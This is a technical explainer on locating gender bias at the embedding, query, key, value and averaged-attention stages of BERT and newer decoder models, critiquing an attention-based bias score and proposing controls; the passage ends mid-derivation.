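# Locating social bias inside a transformer: measurements at the embedding, query, key, value and averaged-attention stages

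## Social bias and the stages of a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each word of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and revise it in a series of layers, using the vectors of the other words. They are trained on large collections of human writing, from which they learn grammar and facts as well as associations between social groups and roles, such as nurses with women and engineers with men. Researchers can read the vectors at any point in the computation, so they can test both whether such an association appears and where in the network it does. *Detecting Gender Bias in Transformer-based Models* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) measured such associations at several points inside every layer of BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018.

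### What counts as social bias

For these measurements, social bias means a systematic association between a social group and a trait or role that the text does not justify. For example, the sentence "He waited while she called the nurse" does not indicate whether the nurse is a man or a woman. If a model's vectors still associate "nurse" more closely with "she" than with "he" across many sentences, whichever pronoun is nearer, the association comes from the training data rather than the text. In "She is a nurse", the association is justified because the sentence itself links the two words.

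Published definitions are wider than this and do not agree with one another. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) includes all "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that stem from historical inequalities of power, which covers an unfairly rejected job application as well as a stereotype. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines bias more simply, as the model assuming that a person has some characteristic because of their group. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which introduces tests of bias in Spanish and Catalan question answering, counts only negative beliefs as stereotypes, which makes the nurse example doubtful, since there is nothing disparaging about nursing. The earlier, narrower definition is enough for measurements inside a network, because they can show that a vector lies closer to one pronoun than to another but not that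 anyone was treated unfairly.

Social bias is unrelated to the "bias terms" of a neural network, the learned constants that a layer adds to a vector after multiplying it by a matrix.

Most studies in this area use English text and two genders. Li and colleagues, for instance, kept only sentences that contain an occupation, a male pronoun and a female pronoun. *Gender Bias in Transformer Models*, a survey by Nemani, Joel and colleagues (2023), lists "binary gender assumption" among its index terms. The method needs changes to work in other languages. In Spanish, a female nurse is an "enfermera" and a male nurse is an "enfermero", so the occupation word often marks the gender that an English test sentence leaves unspecified.

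### One token through a layer of BERT

BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000, and adds a marker at each end. The example sentence becomes ten tokens, counting the full stop. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two main versions of the model. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and represents each token by 768 numbers.

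The starting vector of token $i$ is its embedding, a sum of three learned vectors:

$$x_i = w_i + p_i + s_i$$

Here $w_i$ stands for the word, $p_i$ for its position, and $s_i$ for its segment, which marks the passage the token belongs to when BERT takes two at once. The embedding of "nurse" contains no information about a "he" or "she" elsewhere in the sentence, so if it leans towards the female pronoun, the word has that lean in every sentence.

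Next comes attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, split it into parallel heads, each with its own matrices. BERT-base has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. In each head the layer computes three projections of the token's vector:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V + b_V$$

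These are the query, key and value vectors. Each matrix $W$ takes 768 numbers to 64, and the $b$'s are additive bias terms. Queries and keys determine how much one token attends to another, and values hold what passes between them. The attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64}\right)}$$

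This operation, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The denominator is the same for every $j$, so the ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scaled score of "nurse" with "she" is 1 higher than its scaled score with "he", then "she" gets about 2.7 times the weight of "he", whatever the rest of the sentence contains. For example, if "she" has a weight of 0.30, "he" has a weight of about 0.11.

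The head then averages the value vectors, using these weights:

$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Li and colleagues call the result the averaged attention. In the first layer, the vector for "nurse" can contain information about the two pronouns only from this stage on, because each token's query, key and value are computed from its embedding alone. From the second layer on, the queries, keys and values already contain information from other tokens.

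An output projection joins the results of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers and recombines them:

$$o_i = \mathrm{Concat}\left(a_i^{1}, \dots, a_i^{12}\right) W_O + b_O$$

The layer adds this to the vector with which it began, a shortcut known as the residual connection, and normalises the sum:

$$z_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + o_i), \qquad \mathrm{LN}(u) = \gamma \odot \frac{u - m(u)}{s(u)} + \beta$$

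In the normalisation, $m(u)$ and $s(u)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $u$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The addition carries any association already in $x_i$ past the attention heads, and $x_i$ is often the larger part of the sum.

The last component is the feed-forward network, which widens each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function called GELU, and narrows it again:

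$$f_i = \mathrm{GELU}(z_i W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2$$

A second residual addition and normalisation complete the layer:

$$y_i = \mathrm{LN}(z_i + f_i)$$

The vector $y_i$ is the token's hidden state and serves as $x_i$ in the next layer. The feed-forward network works on each token separately, so it moves no information between "she" and "nurse". Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* that the network can still strengthen or weaken what attention has already moved. It also has the capacity to do so, with about 4.7 million of a layer's 7.1 million parameters in BERT-base.

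After the twelfth layer, BERT converts hidden states into predictions. It learned in training to fill in masked words, so a user can measure bias at the output by extending the example to "He waited while she called the nurse, who had forgotten ___ keys" and comparing the probabilities of "his" and "her".

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove that $b_K$, the term added to every key vector, has no effect on attention. It adds the same amount, $q_i \cdot b_K$, to every score of a given query, and adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. When they replaced $b_K$ with random values between −5 and 5 in models built on RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.4%, whereas doing the same to $b_V$ reduced it to 49.1%. But $b_K$ does change how similar two key vectors look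 when a researcher compares them directly, so part of the measured similarity can come from a term that has no effect on the model's attention.

### How current decoder models differ

BERT is an encoder, so each token attends to the tokens on both sides of it. The models behind today's chatbots are mostly decoders, which produce text one token at a time and attend only to what came before. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, is a typical decoder. Its settings come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

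| | BERT-base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 36 |
| Query heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Key and value heads per layer | 12 | 8 |
| Tokens a word can attend to | all | itself and earlier ones |
| Where position enters | the embedding | queries and keys |
| Normalisation | after each residual addition | before attention and before the feed-forward network |
| Additive terms in query, key and value | yes | no |

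The causal mask restricts attention to earlier tokens by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In the example sentence, "nurse" comes after both pronouns, so it can attend to them but they can't attend to it. If the order is reversed, as in "The nurse waited while he called her", the vector for "nurse" contains no information about either pronoun in any layer. A test sentence for a decoder must therefore put the word under study last.

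With normalisation moved to the front, a layer computes

$$z_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x_i)), \qquad y_i = z_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(z_i))$$

where FFN is the feed-forward network. The queries, keys and values now come from a normalised copy of the hidden state, while the hidden state itself travels on unnormalised, so a researcher has to record which of the two a measurement used. There are exceptions to this layout, as Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, notes: OLMo 2 normalises the output of each block before adding it back, and Gemma 3 normalises both before and after attention.

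Rotary encoding puts position into the queries and keys instead of the embedding, by rotating each vector through an angle that depends on the token's position. *Translution* (2025) gives the formulas, in which the values are unchanged and the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them, not on their absolute positions. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that the rotation preserves the vector's length. Before rotation, a query reflects the token's content, but after rotation a comparison between "nurse" and "she" also reflects how many words lie between them.

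Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads but 8 key heads, so four query heads share each key head and its values. Editing one key head to remove a bias therefore changes the attention of four query heads. Qwen3 also normalises queries and keys inside the attention block, which adds another place to measure bias.

Two comparisons of model designs help show how far this one model represents others. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a running count of published designs, Raschka classifies 65 of 101 model cards under shared-key attention or close variants of it. Another 24 use latent attention, which compresses keys and values into a shorter vector and expands them again, and only 3 keep BERT's arrangement of separate keys for every head. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) compared the code of models in the widely used Hugging Face library. A layer there has three main blocks of code, and 39 of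 the 48 architectures added in 2025 reuse two or all three from an earlier model. Llama is the most common source, though part of that overlap reflects how the library's programmers write code.

In some recent models, the stages differ between layers. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet, followed by one full-attention layer. The recurrent layers keep a running memory instead of softmax attention weights, so a bias score that relies on those weights applies to only a quarter of the model's layers.

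### Why the location matters

Li and colleagues observe that before 2021, research on gender bias concentrated on the embedding layer or on the output of the whole model. Embedding studies showed that the vector for "nurse" can lie closer to female words and the vector for "engineer" to male ones. Output studies compared the sentences that models produced or rated as more likely. An engineer cannot tell from either kind of measurement which part of the model to repair. If a model rates "her keys" as more likely for the nurse, the cause may be the word's own embedding, a few heads that attend too strongly to "she", or a feed-forward network that adds femaleness to any vector resembling "nurse". Each cause needs a different remedy, and correcting the embedding does little if later layers restore the association.

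Treating each layer as a single unit can also hide differences within it. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on vectors from eight points in each layer, in more than 144,000 evaluations of vision and language models. The results depended on both the layer and the point within it. For language models, the output of the second normalisation at 60% of the network's depth recovered on average 86% of the gain available from searching every location. The study tested general classification rather than social bias and did not separate queries, keys and values, so it supports measuring within layers but does not show where a stereotype would lie.

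### Three questions a measurement can answer

To test whether a group attribute such as gender is readable at one stage, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover it from the vectors there. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but that alone does not show social bias. The information often should be there, because a model that could not distinguish "she" from "he" would make grammatical errors.

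Testing whether a stage ties a group to a stereotype requires comparing the group with a role. At the query and key stages, one might test whether "nurse" matches "she" better than "he", and whether "engineer" shows the opposite pattern. Such an association meets the definition of social bias at that stage, but it may not carry any further. Suppose a head gives "she" a weight of 0.30 and "he" a weight of 0.11. If its value vectors for the two pronouns are almost identical, swapping the weights would hardly change the average, so the imbalance has almost no effect on the rest of the network.

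Only an intervention can show whether the output depends on the bias measured at a given stage. The researcher changes the vectors at that stage, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the probabilities of "his" and "her" change. This step is needed in practice because bias in a model's representations may not predict bias in its outputs. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) calls these intrinsic and extrinsic bias, and cites several studies in which the two fail to correlate. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews a comparison across hundreds of trained models that found no reliable relation between them, and notes that an internal score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

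## Scoring bias from attention and gender-swapped sentences

To test whether a stage ties a gender to an occupation, researchers need a score they can compare between stages. Li and colleagues compute theirs from attention weights. They measure how much attention an occupation word gives to the male and female pronouns in its sentence, then swap the genders and measure again.

### The calculation

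The score needs a sentence with at least one male pronoun, at least one female pronoun and an occupation, such as "He waited while she called the engineer". Where a sentence names several occupations, Li and colleagues use the last. They take the attention weights of one head and add up those that run from the occupation, at position $k$, to the male pronouns $M$ and to the female pronouns $F$:

$$T_m = \sum_{i \in M} \alpha_{ki}, \qquad T_f = \sum_{j \in F} \alpha_{kj}$$

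They then divide both sums by the root of their summed squares and subtract the female result from the male one:

$$b = \frac{T_m - T_f}{\sqrt{T_m^2 + T_f^2}}$$

$b$ is 1 if the male pronouns receive all the attention that goes to pronouns, −1 if the female pronouns do, and 0 if the two sums are equal. The gender swap turns the sentence into "She waited while he called the engineer", and the same steps give a second value $b'$. The final score is the product $b \times b'$. If it is positive, the same gender received more attention in both versions, and Li and colleagues record a bias.

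Suppose that "engineer" gives 0.06 of its attention to "he" and 0.03 to "she". The square root of the summed squares is 0.067, so $b$ is the difference, 0.03, divided by 0.067, or 0.447. If the swapped sentence gives 0.05 to "he" and 0.04 to "she", $b'$ is 0.156 and the product is 0.07, which counts as bias. If the swapped sentence instead gives 0.03 to "he" and 0.06 to "she", $b'$ is −0.447 and the product is −0.20. The pronoun at the start of the sentence then received 0.06 both times, so position explains the whole preference.

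The division removes the absolute size of the sums, so weights of 0.006 and 0.003 also give 0.447. This matters in BERT because most attention goes to neither pronoun. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 fell on the markers that separate or end passages. A head that almost ignores the pronouns can score as high as one that attends to them strongly. A careful study would report $T_m + T_f$ beside the score.

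Zero is also a low threshold. If gender had no influence and the signs of $b$ and $b'$ were random and independent, half of all heads would still have a positive product.

### What the product measures

Any pair of scores can take the form

$$b = g + p, \qquad b' = g - p$$

with $g = (b + b')/2$ and $p = (b - b')/2$. The gender effect $g$ is the part of the preference that follows the gender when the pronouns change places, and the position effect $p$ is the part that stays with the place. Multiplying the two scores gives

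$$b \times b' = (g + p)(g - p) = g^2 - p^2$$

So the product is positive only when the gender effect is larger than the position effect.

"Position" here covers everything that stays in place during the swap, including grammar. Li and colleagues' example begins "She accompanied him on stage" and ends with the same woman becoming a nurse. The sentence identifies the nurse as "she", so attention from "nurse" to "she" is justified and is not social bias. After the swap, the nurse is "he". A head that follows the grammar attends to the subject both times, and the effect goes into $p$, as it should. BERT has such heads. Clark and colleagues found one in layer 5 that correctly linked a word to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time. They also found nine heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous or next word, and in these heads distance matters far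 more than gender. The effect of having unequal numbers of male and female pronouns also goes into $p$, because the swap turns two male pronouns and one female into two female and one male.

The table shows what the product does to different combinations of the two effects.

| Case | $b$ | $b'$ | $g$ | $p$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" ahead in both versions | 0.447 | 0.156 | 0.302 | 0.146 | 0.070 |
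| "She" ahead in both versions | −0.447 | −0.156 | −0.302 | −0.146 | 0.070 |
| Preference reverses with the swap | 0.447 | −0.447 | 0 | 0.447 | −0.200 |
| Stage A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Stage B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.038 |

A preference for "he" and an equal preference for "she" have the same product, so its sign doesn't show which gender the head favours. Stage B also looks more biased than stage A, even though its gender effect is smaller, because position matters less there. For the same reason, the negative averages that Li and colleagues report at the averaged-attention stage mean only that position has a larger effect than gender, and a gender effect may still be present.

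Reporting $g$ and $p$ separately solves both problems and needs no new measurements. As defined above, $p$ is positive when attention favours the position that the male pronoun had in the original sentence, which can be first or second. Before averaging $p$ over sentences, a researcher should therefore reverse its sign where the male pronoun originally came second, so that a positive $p$ always means that attention favours the first pronoun.

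Averaging over both orders is standard practice elsewhere. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the simplest crossover trial, in which some patients take treatment A and then B, others take B and then A, and the estimated effect is an average of the differences within each patient. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, one of the two works from which Li and colleagues took the gender swap, defined the bias of an occupation as the mean signed difference in score between matched sentences. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, showed 22 language models pairs of CVs, each pair twice with the male and female names exchanged. The models chose the candidate with the female name in 56.9% of cases. Most of them also tended to choose whichever candidate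 came first, which Rozado reports separately.

For sentences with one pronoun of each gender, the measure can be refined by replacing $b$ with the logarithm of $T_m / T_f$, which exactly equals the difference between the two pronouns' scores before the softmax. Gender and position effects that add up in those scores also add up in the logarithm, but only approximately in $b$. In the worked example, the logarithms are 0.693 and 0.223, so $g$ is 0.458. With position averaged out, "he" receives about 1.6 times the attention of "she".

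### Stereotype and general preference

A positive $g$ for "engineer" could reflect a stereotype or a general preference for male pronouns. If the preference is general, the head attends more to "he" by the same amount for "nurse", "teacher" and every other occupation. *Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) calls this general preference skew and uses "stereotype" only for differences between occupations. In the paper's tests of BERT and related models, those with more skew tended to have less stereotype, so a score that combines the two can hide a change in either.

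Comparing $g$ across occupations separates the overall skew towards "he" from occupational stereotypes. Suppose $g$ is 0.40 for "engineer" and 0.10 for "nurse". The mean, 0.25, is the overall skew. "Engineer" is 0.15 above the mean and "nurse" is 0.15 below it, which matches the stereotype even though "nurse" attends more to "he" than to "she". With no position effect, the products would be 0.16 and 0.01, and a reader would conclude that the head is biased about engineers and hardly at all about nurses.

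Language models can favor female characters overall and still reproduce gender stereotypes about jobs. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o, for stories about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only 5. Yet the ranking of occupations by their share of male characters still resembled people's ratings of how male each job seems. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings with a maximum of 1, was between 0.46 and 0.74 for the ten models. Every model's ranking agreed more closely with these ratings than with US employment figures.

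*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found an average shift in the opposite direction. In an occupation where about 36% of workers are women, the models it tested produced a share of women 6.1 percentage points below the employment figure. But they too exaggerated the differences between occupations, with too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones. Since the average shift changed direction between the two studies while the exaggeration persisted, there is good reason to estimate the two effects separately inside a network as well.

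With enough occupations, a researcher can plot $g$ against people's ratings of each job, or against its share of men, and fit a line. The slope measures the stereotype, and the height of the line at the middle of the scale measures the skew. Employment figures serve only to order the occupations. They don't justify the association, because even if most engineers are men, a sentence that doesn't specify the engineer's gender leaves it open.

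### Choosing the sentences

Li and colleagues took their sentences from Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training text, and their filter kept 60,548 out of more than two million. The sentences are natural and varied, but those that mention nurses differ from those that mention engineers in many ways besides the occupation, so a difference in $g$ between the two words may come from the rest of the sentence. BERT was also trained on the original sentences but not on most of the swapped ones, and any effect of that familiarity is included in both $g$ and $p$.

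Wikipedia also writes mostly about real people, which makes some swaps invalid. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test set for pronoun resolution, excludes swapped sentences that contradict common knowledge, for example by changing the gender of a historical figure, or that change or obscure whom a pronoun refers to. Lu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving a gendered word alone when it refers to someone with a proper name. That works for training data, but it would remove the swap that the attention score depends on. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) swaps the names too. It pairs the 2,500 most frequent male first names in US records with as many female ones, matched by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates a gender. If "Mary" stays in the sentence while her "she" becomes "he", the swap reverses only some of the gender information, and $g$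 no longer isolates gender.

Templates avoid most of these difficulties. "He waited while she called the ___" works with any occupation, names no real person and doesn't link the worker to either pronoun. But the results may depend on the wording of a few artificial sentences, so a study should use many templates and check that each ranks the occupations in a similar order. Natural sentences can also be used to test whether the pattern holds in ordinary text.

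Grammatical case can affect the comparison in either kind of sentence. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) uses 360 templates, divided equally among subject forms such as "he", object forms such as "him" and possessives such as "his", to test whether models can work out whom each pronoun refers to. FLAN-T5-xl, one of the two most accurate models, was right for 94.3% of subject forms but only 81.9% of object forms. Bias also differed between forms of the same pronoun, such as "him" and "his". When "She accompanied him" becomes "He accompanied her", the male measurement comes from "him" in one version and from "he" in the other. Averaging the two versions cancels the effect of case only if that effect is equally large for both genders. This problem does not occur in "He waited while she called the engineer", where both pronouns are subjects before and after the swap.

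The swap can go wrong at "her", which corresponds to both "him" and "his". "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him", and replacing every "her" with the same male form makes the sentence ungrammatical. Lu and colleagues choose the form by part of speech. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) does the same with an automatic tagger, but always turns "his" into "her" because sentences that need "hers" are rare. A tagging error changes the grammar as well as the gender, so a sample of the swapped sentences is worth reading before scoring them.

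### Occupations split into several tokens

When BERT splits an occupation into pieces, each piece has its own row of attention weights. About 8% of the words that Clark and colleagues analysed were split. They average the pieces' weights for attention from a split word and add them for attention to it, which keeps the total attention from every word at 1. This score measures attention from the occupation, so the averaging rule applies. If an occupation has two pieces whose attention weights to "she" are 0.04 and 0.08, the occupation's weight to "she" is 0.06.

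Other studies handle split words differently. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses the first piece's vector to represent the whole word, which is simple but may miss what the later pieces contribute. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) removed split occupations from one of their test sets for GPT-2, a decoder from OpenAI, and kept 169. This avoids choosing a rule but limits the comparison to common occupations. A study should apply the same rule at every stage, because otherwise a difference between stages may come from the change of rule.

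### The score in decoder models

In a decoder, the causal mask can make the score meaningless. In "He told the engineer that she was late", "engineer" can attend to "he" but not to the later "she", so $b$ is 1. After the swap, the only pronoun it can attend to is "she", so $b'$ is −1. The product is −1 and $g$ is 0 for every head in every such model, however strong its stereotypes. If both pronouns follow the occupation, both sums are zero and the score is undefined.

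One solution is to put the occupation last, as in the template above. The alternative is to measure attention in the other direction, from a final pronoun back to two occupations. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) gives an early example from GPT-2, in which a doctor asks a nurse a question. In one head, a following "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig and colleagues tested this systematically with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", in which the swap changes only the last word. The occupations stay in place, so their position cannot explain a difference between the attention that "she" and "he" give to "nurse". However, they warn that attention often falls on a word next to the relevant one. One of the three heads with the strongest influence on the model's bias attended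 to the words after the stereotyped occupation, so a score based only on attention to the occupation would miss it.

When the occupation comes last, it can attend to both pronouns, but their positions are still not equivalent. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in simplified networks with only attention layers and a causal mask, the first token's influence grows with depth until it dominates. This happens because later words take in its content both directly and through the words between. Rotary encoding partly offsets this by favouring nearby words within a layer. The position effect in a decoder can therefore change from layer to layer, and the product may rise or fall with depth while $g$ stays the same.

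## Placing a detector at the embedding, query, key, value and averaged-attention stages

The score in the previous section uses the model's own attention weights, which a layer computes at only one point, from its queries and keys, so embeddings, values and hidden states have none. To score every stage in the same way, Li and colleagues attach a small attention computation to each one and call it a gender bias detector.

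### How the detector works

The detector takes the vectors at one stage and splits each into 12 slices of 64 numbers, one for each head. It then runs attention within each slice as BERT does, but with identity matrices in place of the learned $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. An identity matrix leaves a vector unchanged, so each slice serves as its own query, key and value. If $h_i$ is the slice of token $i$, the detector's attention weight is

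$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot h_j / 8)}{\sum_m \exp(h_i \cdot h_m / 8)}$$

where 8 is the square root of 64. The weights that run from the occupation to the pronouns give the score $b$, the gender-swapped sentence gives $b'$, and the product is the result for that slice.

For a sentence with one pronoun of each gender, the calculation becomes much simpler. The denominator cancels, so the other words in the sentence drop out, and $b$ depends only on the difference between two dot products:

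$$d = \frac{h_{\text{nurse}} \cdot h_{\text{he}} - h_{\text{nurse}} \cdot h_{\text{she}}}{8}, \qquad b = \frac{e^{d} - 1}{\sqrt{e^{2d} + 1}}$$

The detector compares "nurse" with each pronoun and records which dot product is larger. Using the identity matrix for the values does not affect the score, which depends only on the weights.

Queries, keys, values and averaged attention already come in 12 sets of 64 numbers, but the detector has to cut the 768 numbers of an embedding or layer output into 12 blocks. The order of those 768 numbers is arbitrary. A programmer could shuffle them, rearrange the weight matrices to match, and get a model with the same outputs but different blocks. At these two stages, a "biased head" is therefore just a block of numbers with a positive score. A single dot product over all 768 numbers avoids this problem.

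### The 61 positions

In BERT-base, one detector reads the embedding output, and five more in each of the 12 layers read the queries, keys, values, averaged attention and layer output. That makes 61 positions with 12 slices each, or 732 scores for every sentence and its swapped version.

At the first four of these positions, which are the embedding and the first layer's queries, keys and values, the score depends only on the occupation, the pronouns and their places in the sentence. At the embedding, the effects of gender and position separate almost exactly. In "He waited while she called the nurse", "he" is token 1 and "she" is token 4, counting the opening marker as 0. Apart from a normalisation that BERT applies to the embedding, the difference over all 768 numbers is

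$$x_{\text{nurse}} \cdot x_{\text{he}} - x_{\text{nurse}} \cdot x_{\text{she}} = x_{\text{nurse}} \cdot (w_{\text{he}} - w_{\text{she}}) + x_{\text{nurse}} \cdot (p_1 - p_4)$$

The swap leaves the first term unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. The first term is therefore the lean of the word "nurse" itself, which provides a baseline for the later stages.

### What Li and colleagues found

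Li and colleagues ran the detectors on their 60,548 Wikipedia sentences. They published the results only as plots, which show how the stages rank but not the exact values.

| Stage | Mean score | Share of heads with a positive score | Increases over the preceding stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | below queries and keys | below queries and keys | (first position) |
| Queries and keys | highest | highest | more frequent than elsewhere |
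| Values | much lower | lower | more frequent than elsewhere |
| Averaged attention | negative | below the layer output | unusual |
| Layer output | higher again | higher again | common again |

The pattern repeats in every layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the query and key matrices "introduce" far more of the bias than any other part of the model, and that averaging reduces it.

The values score far below the queries and keys but still appear among the stages that increase bias. This is possible because all three are computed from the same layer input, and each is compared with that input. The averaged-attention score is harder to interpret because that stage follows all three. A head averages only its values, so only the step from values to averaged attention compares the same vectors before and after averaging. A drop from the query score to the averaged-attention score compares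 two different kinds of vector.

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ can enlarge a difference between two tokens' input vectors but can't create one, so "introduce" is also too strong a word for what they do. Each query is a linear function of one token's input vector, so if "he" and "she" had the same input vector, they would have the same query.

### What the query and key detectors compare

BERT compares queries with keys, but the query-stage detector compares queries with other queries, and the key-stage detector compares keys with other keys. These comparisons can give opposite results. For example, in a head with two-dimensional vectors, the queries of "nurse" and "he" might both be (2, 0) and the query of "she" (0, 2). The query-stage detector then computes a dot product of 4 between "nurse" and "he" and 0 between "nurse" and "she". If the key of "he" is (0, 2) and the key of "she" is (2, 0), the model's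 own scores for "nurse" are 0 with "he" and 4 with "she", so "nurse" attends more to "she" even though the detector's scores favor "he".

The query detector's result can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $P$, and $W_K$ by the transposed inverse of $P$, leaves every attention weight unchanged. For example, if the queries are (1, 1) for "nurse", (2, 0) for "he" and (0, 1) for "she", the detector's dot products are 2 for "he" and 1 for "she". Doubling the second number of every query and halving the second number of every key leaves the attention weights and the model's outputs exactly the same, but changes the dot products to 2 for "he" and 4 for "she". *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that the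 same freedom exists between the value and output projections, so it also affects the detectors at the values and the averaged attention.

Two studies have partly measured how much trained models differ in this way. In the simplest case, a head's queries are multiplied by some number $c$ and its keys are divided by $c$. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, examined eight public models and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would balance the paired projections. Because the detector multiplies queries by queries, these factors would change its dot products by between −30% and +16%. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), whose tool *AttentionViz* plots queries and keys together, found that queries were on average 0.41 longer than keys in BERT but 4.59 shorter in GPT-2. Unequal scaling is therefore probably a small problem for comparing the query and key detectors in BERT and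 a large one in GPT-2. Neither study measured the more general changes in the example above, which can reverse the preferred pronoun.

The key detector has a further fault. As Namazifar and colleagues proved, the additive term $b_K$ has no effect on attention. They also trained GPT-2 from scratch with and without it, and the average test loss was 2.9251 in one case and 2.9250 in the other. But when keys are multiplied by keys, $b_K$ adds

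$$\frac{b_K \cdot (k_{\text{he}} - k_{\text{she}})}{8}$$

to $d$. This amount doesn't depend on the occupation, and it follows the gender when the pronouns change places. It therefore looks like a general preference for one pronoun and can make the product positive. Subtracting $b_K$ from every key before the comparison removes it.

### The effect of vector length

The detector's score also depends on how long the vectors are. Doubling the length of every vector at a stage leaves their directions unchanged but multiplies every dot product by four. If $d$ was 0.25, it becomes 1, and $b$ rises from 0.17 to 0.59. With no position effect, the product rises more than elevenfold, from 0.03 to 0.35.

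Vectors at different stages have different lengths for reasons unrelated to gender. BERT normalises its embeddings and layer outputs, which gives each vector a length of $\sqrt{768}$, about 27.7, before a learned rescaling. It does not normalise queries, keys or values, so their lengths depend on the learned matrices. The high mean scores of the queries and keys could be partly due to longer vectors.

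A value vector's length also affects how much it contributes to the average. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens in GPT-2 that receive little attention can have very long value vectors. A token with an attention weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice as long as the contribution from a token with a weight of 1 and a value vector of length 1. A few long vectors can therefore determine most of the result at the averaged-attention stage.

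However, vector length cannot explain all of the 2021 results. Multiplying every vector at a stage by the same factor changes the size of $d$ in both versions of a sentence but never its sign, so the share of heads with a positive product stays the same. That share was also highest at the queries and keys. The share is therefore stronger evidence than the mean, though the detector may still be comparing the wrong vectors.

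### Why averaged attention scores below zero

The product compares the gender effect $g$ with the position effect $p$, so it can turn negative at this stage even when bias has not decreased. Suppose $g$ is 0.30 and $p$ is 0.20 at the value stage, which gives a product of 0.05. If averaging leaves $g$ at 0.30 but raises $p$ to 0.40, the product falls to −0.07, and the same gender effect is counted as no bias.

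$p$ probably rises at this stage because several of BERT's heads attend mostly to a neighbouring word. In "He waited while she called the nurse", a head that attends to the next word puts the value vector of "waited" in the place of "he" and that of "called" in the place of "she". The detector then compares "nurse" with two verbs. Swapping the pronouns doesn't move the verbs, so any preference for one verb stays with that verb and is counted in $p$. Li and colleagues did not report $g$ and $p$ separately, so their results can't confirm this.

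### Controls

The most important control is to use the model's real query–key weights, which replaces the query and key detectors with a single measurement for each of the 144 heads. This measurement avoids the $b_K$ problem and depends only on the product of the two projections. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) measures this product because it stays the same when the query and key coordinates change together.

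The values need a similar correction. Instead of comparing value vectors with one another, a researcher can compute what each pronoun contributes to the vector for "nurse" after the output projection:

$$c_{\text{he}} = \alpha_{\text{nurse},\text{he}}\, v_{\text{he}} W_O, \qquad c_{\text{she}} = \alpha_{\text{nurse},\text{she}}\, v_{\text{she}} W_O$$

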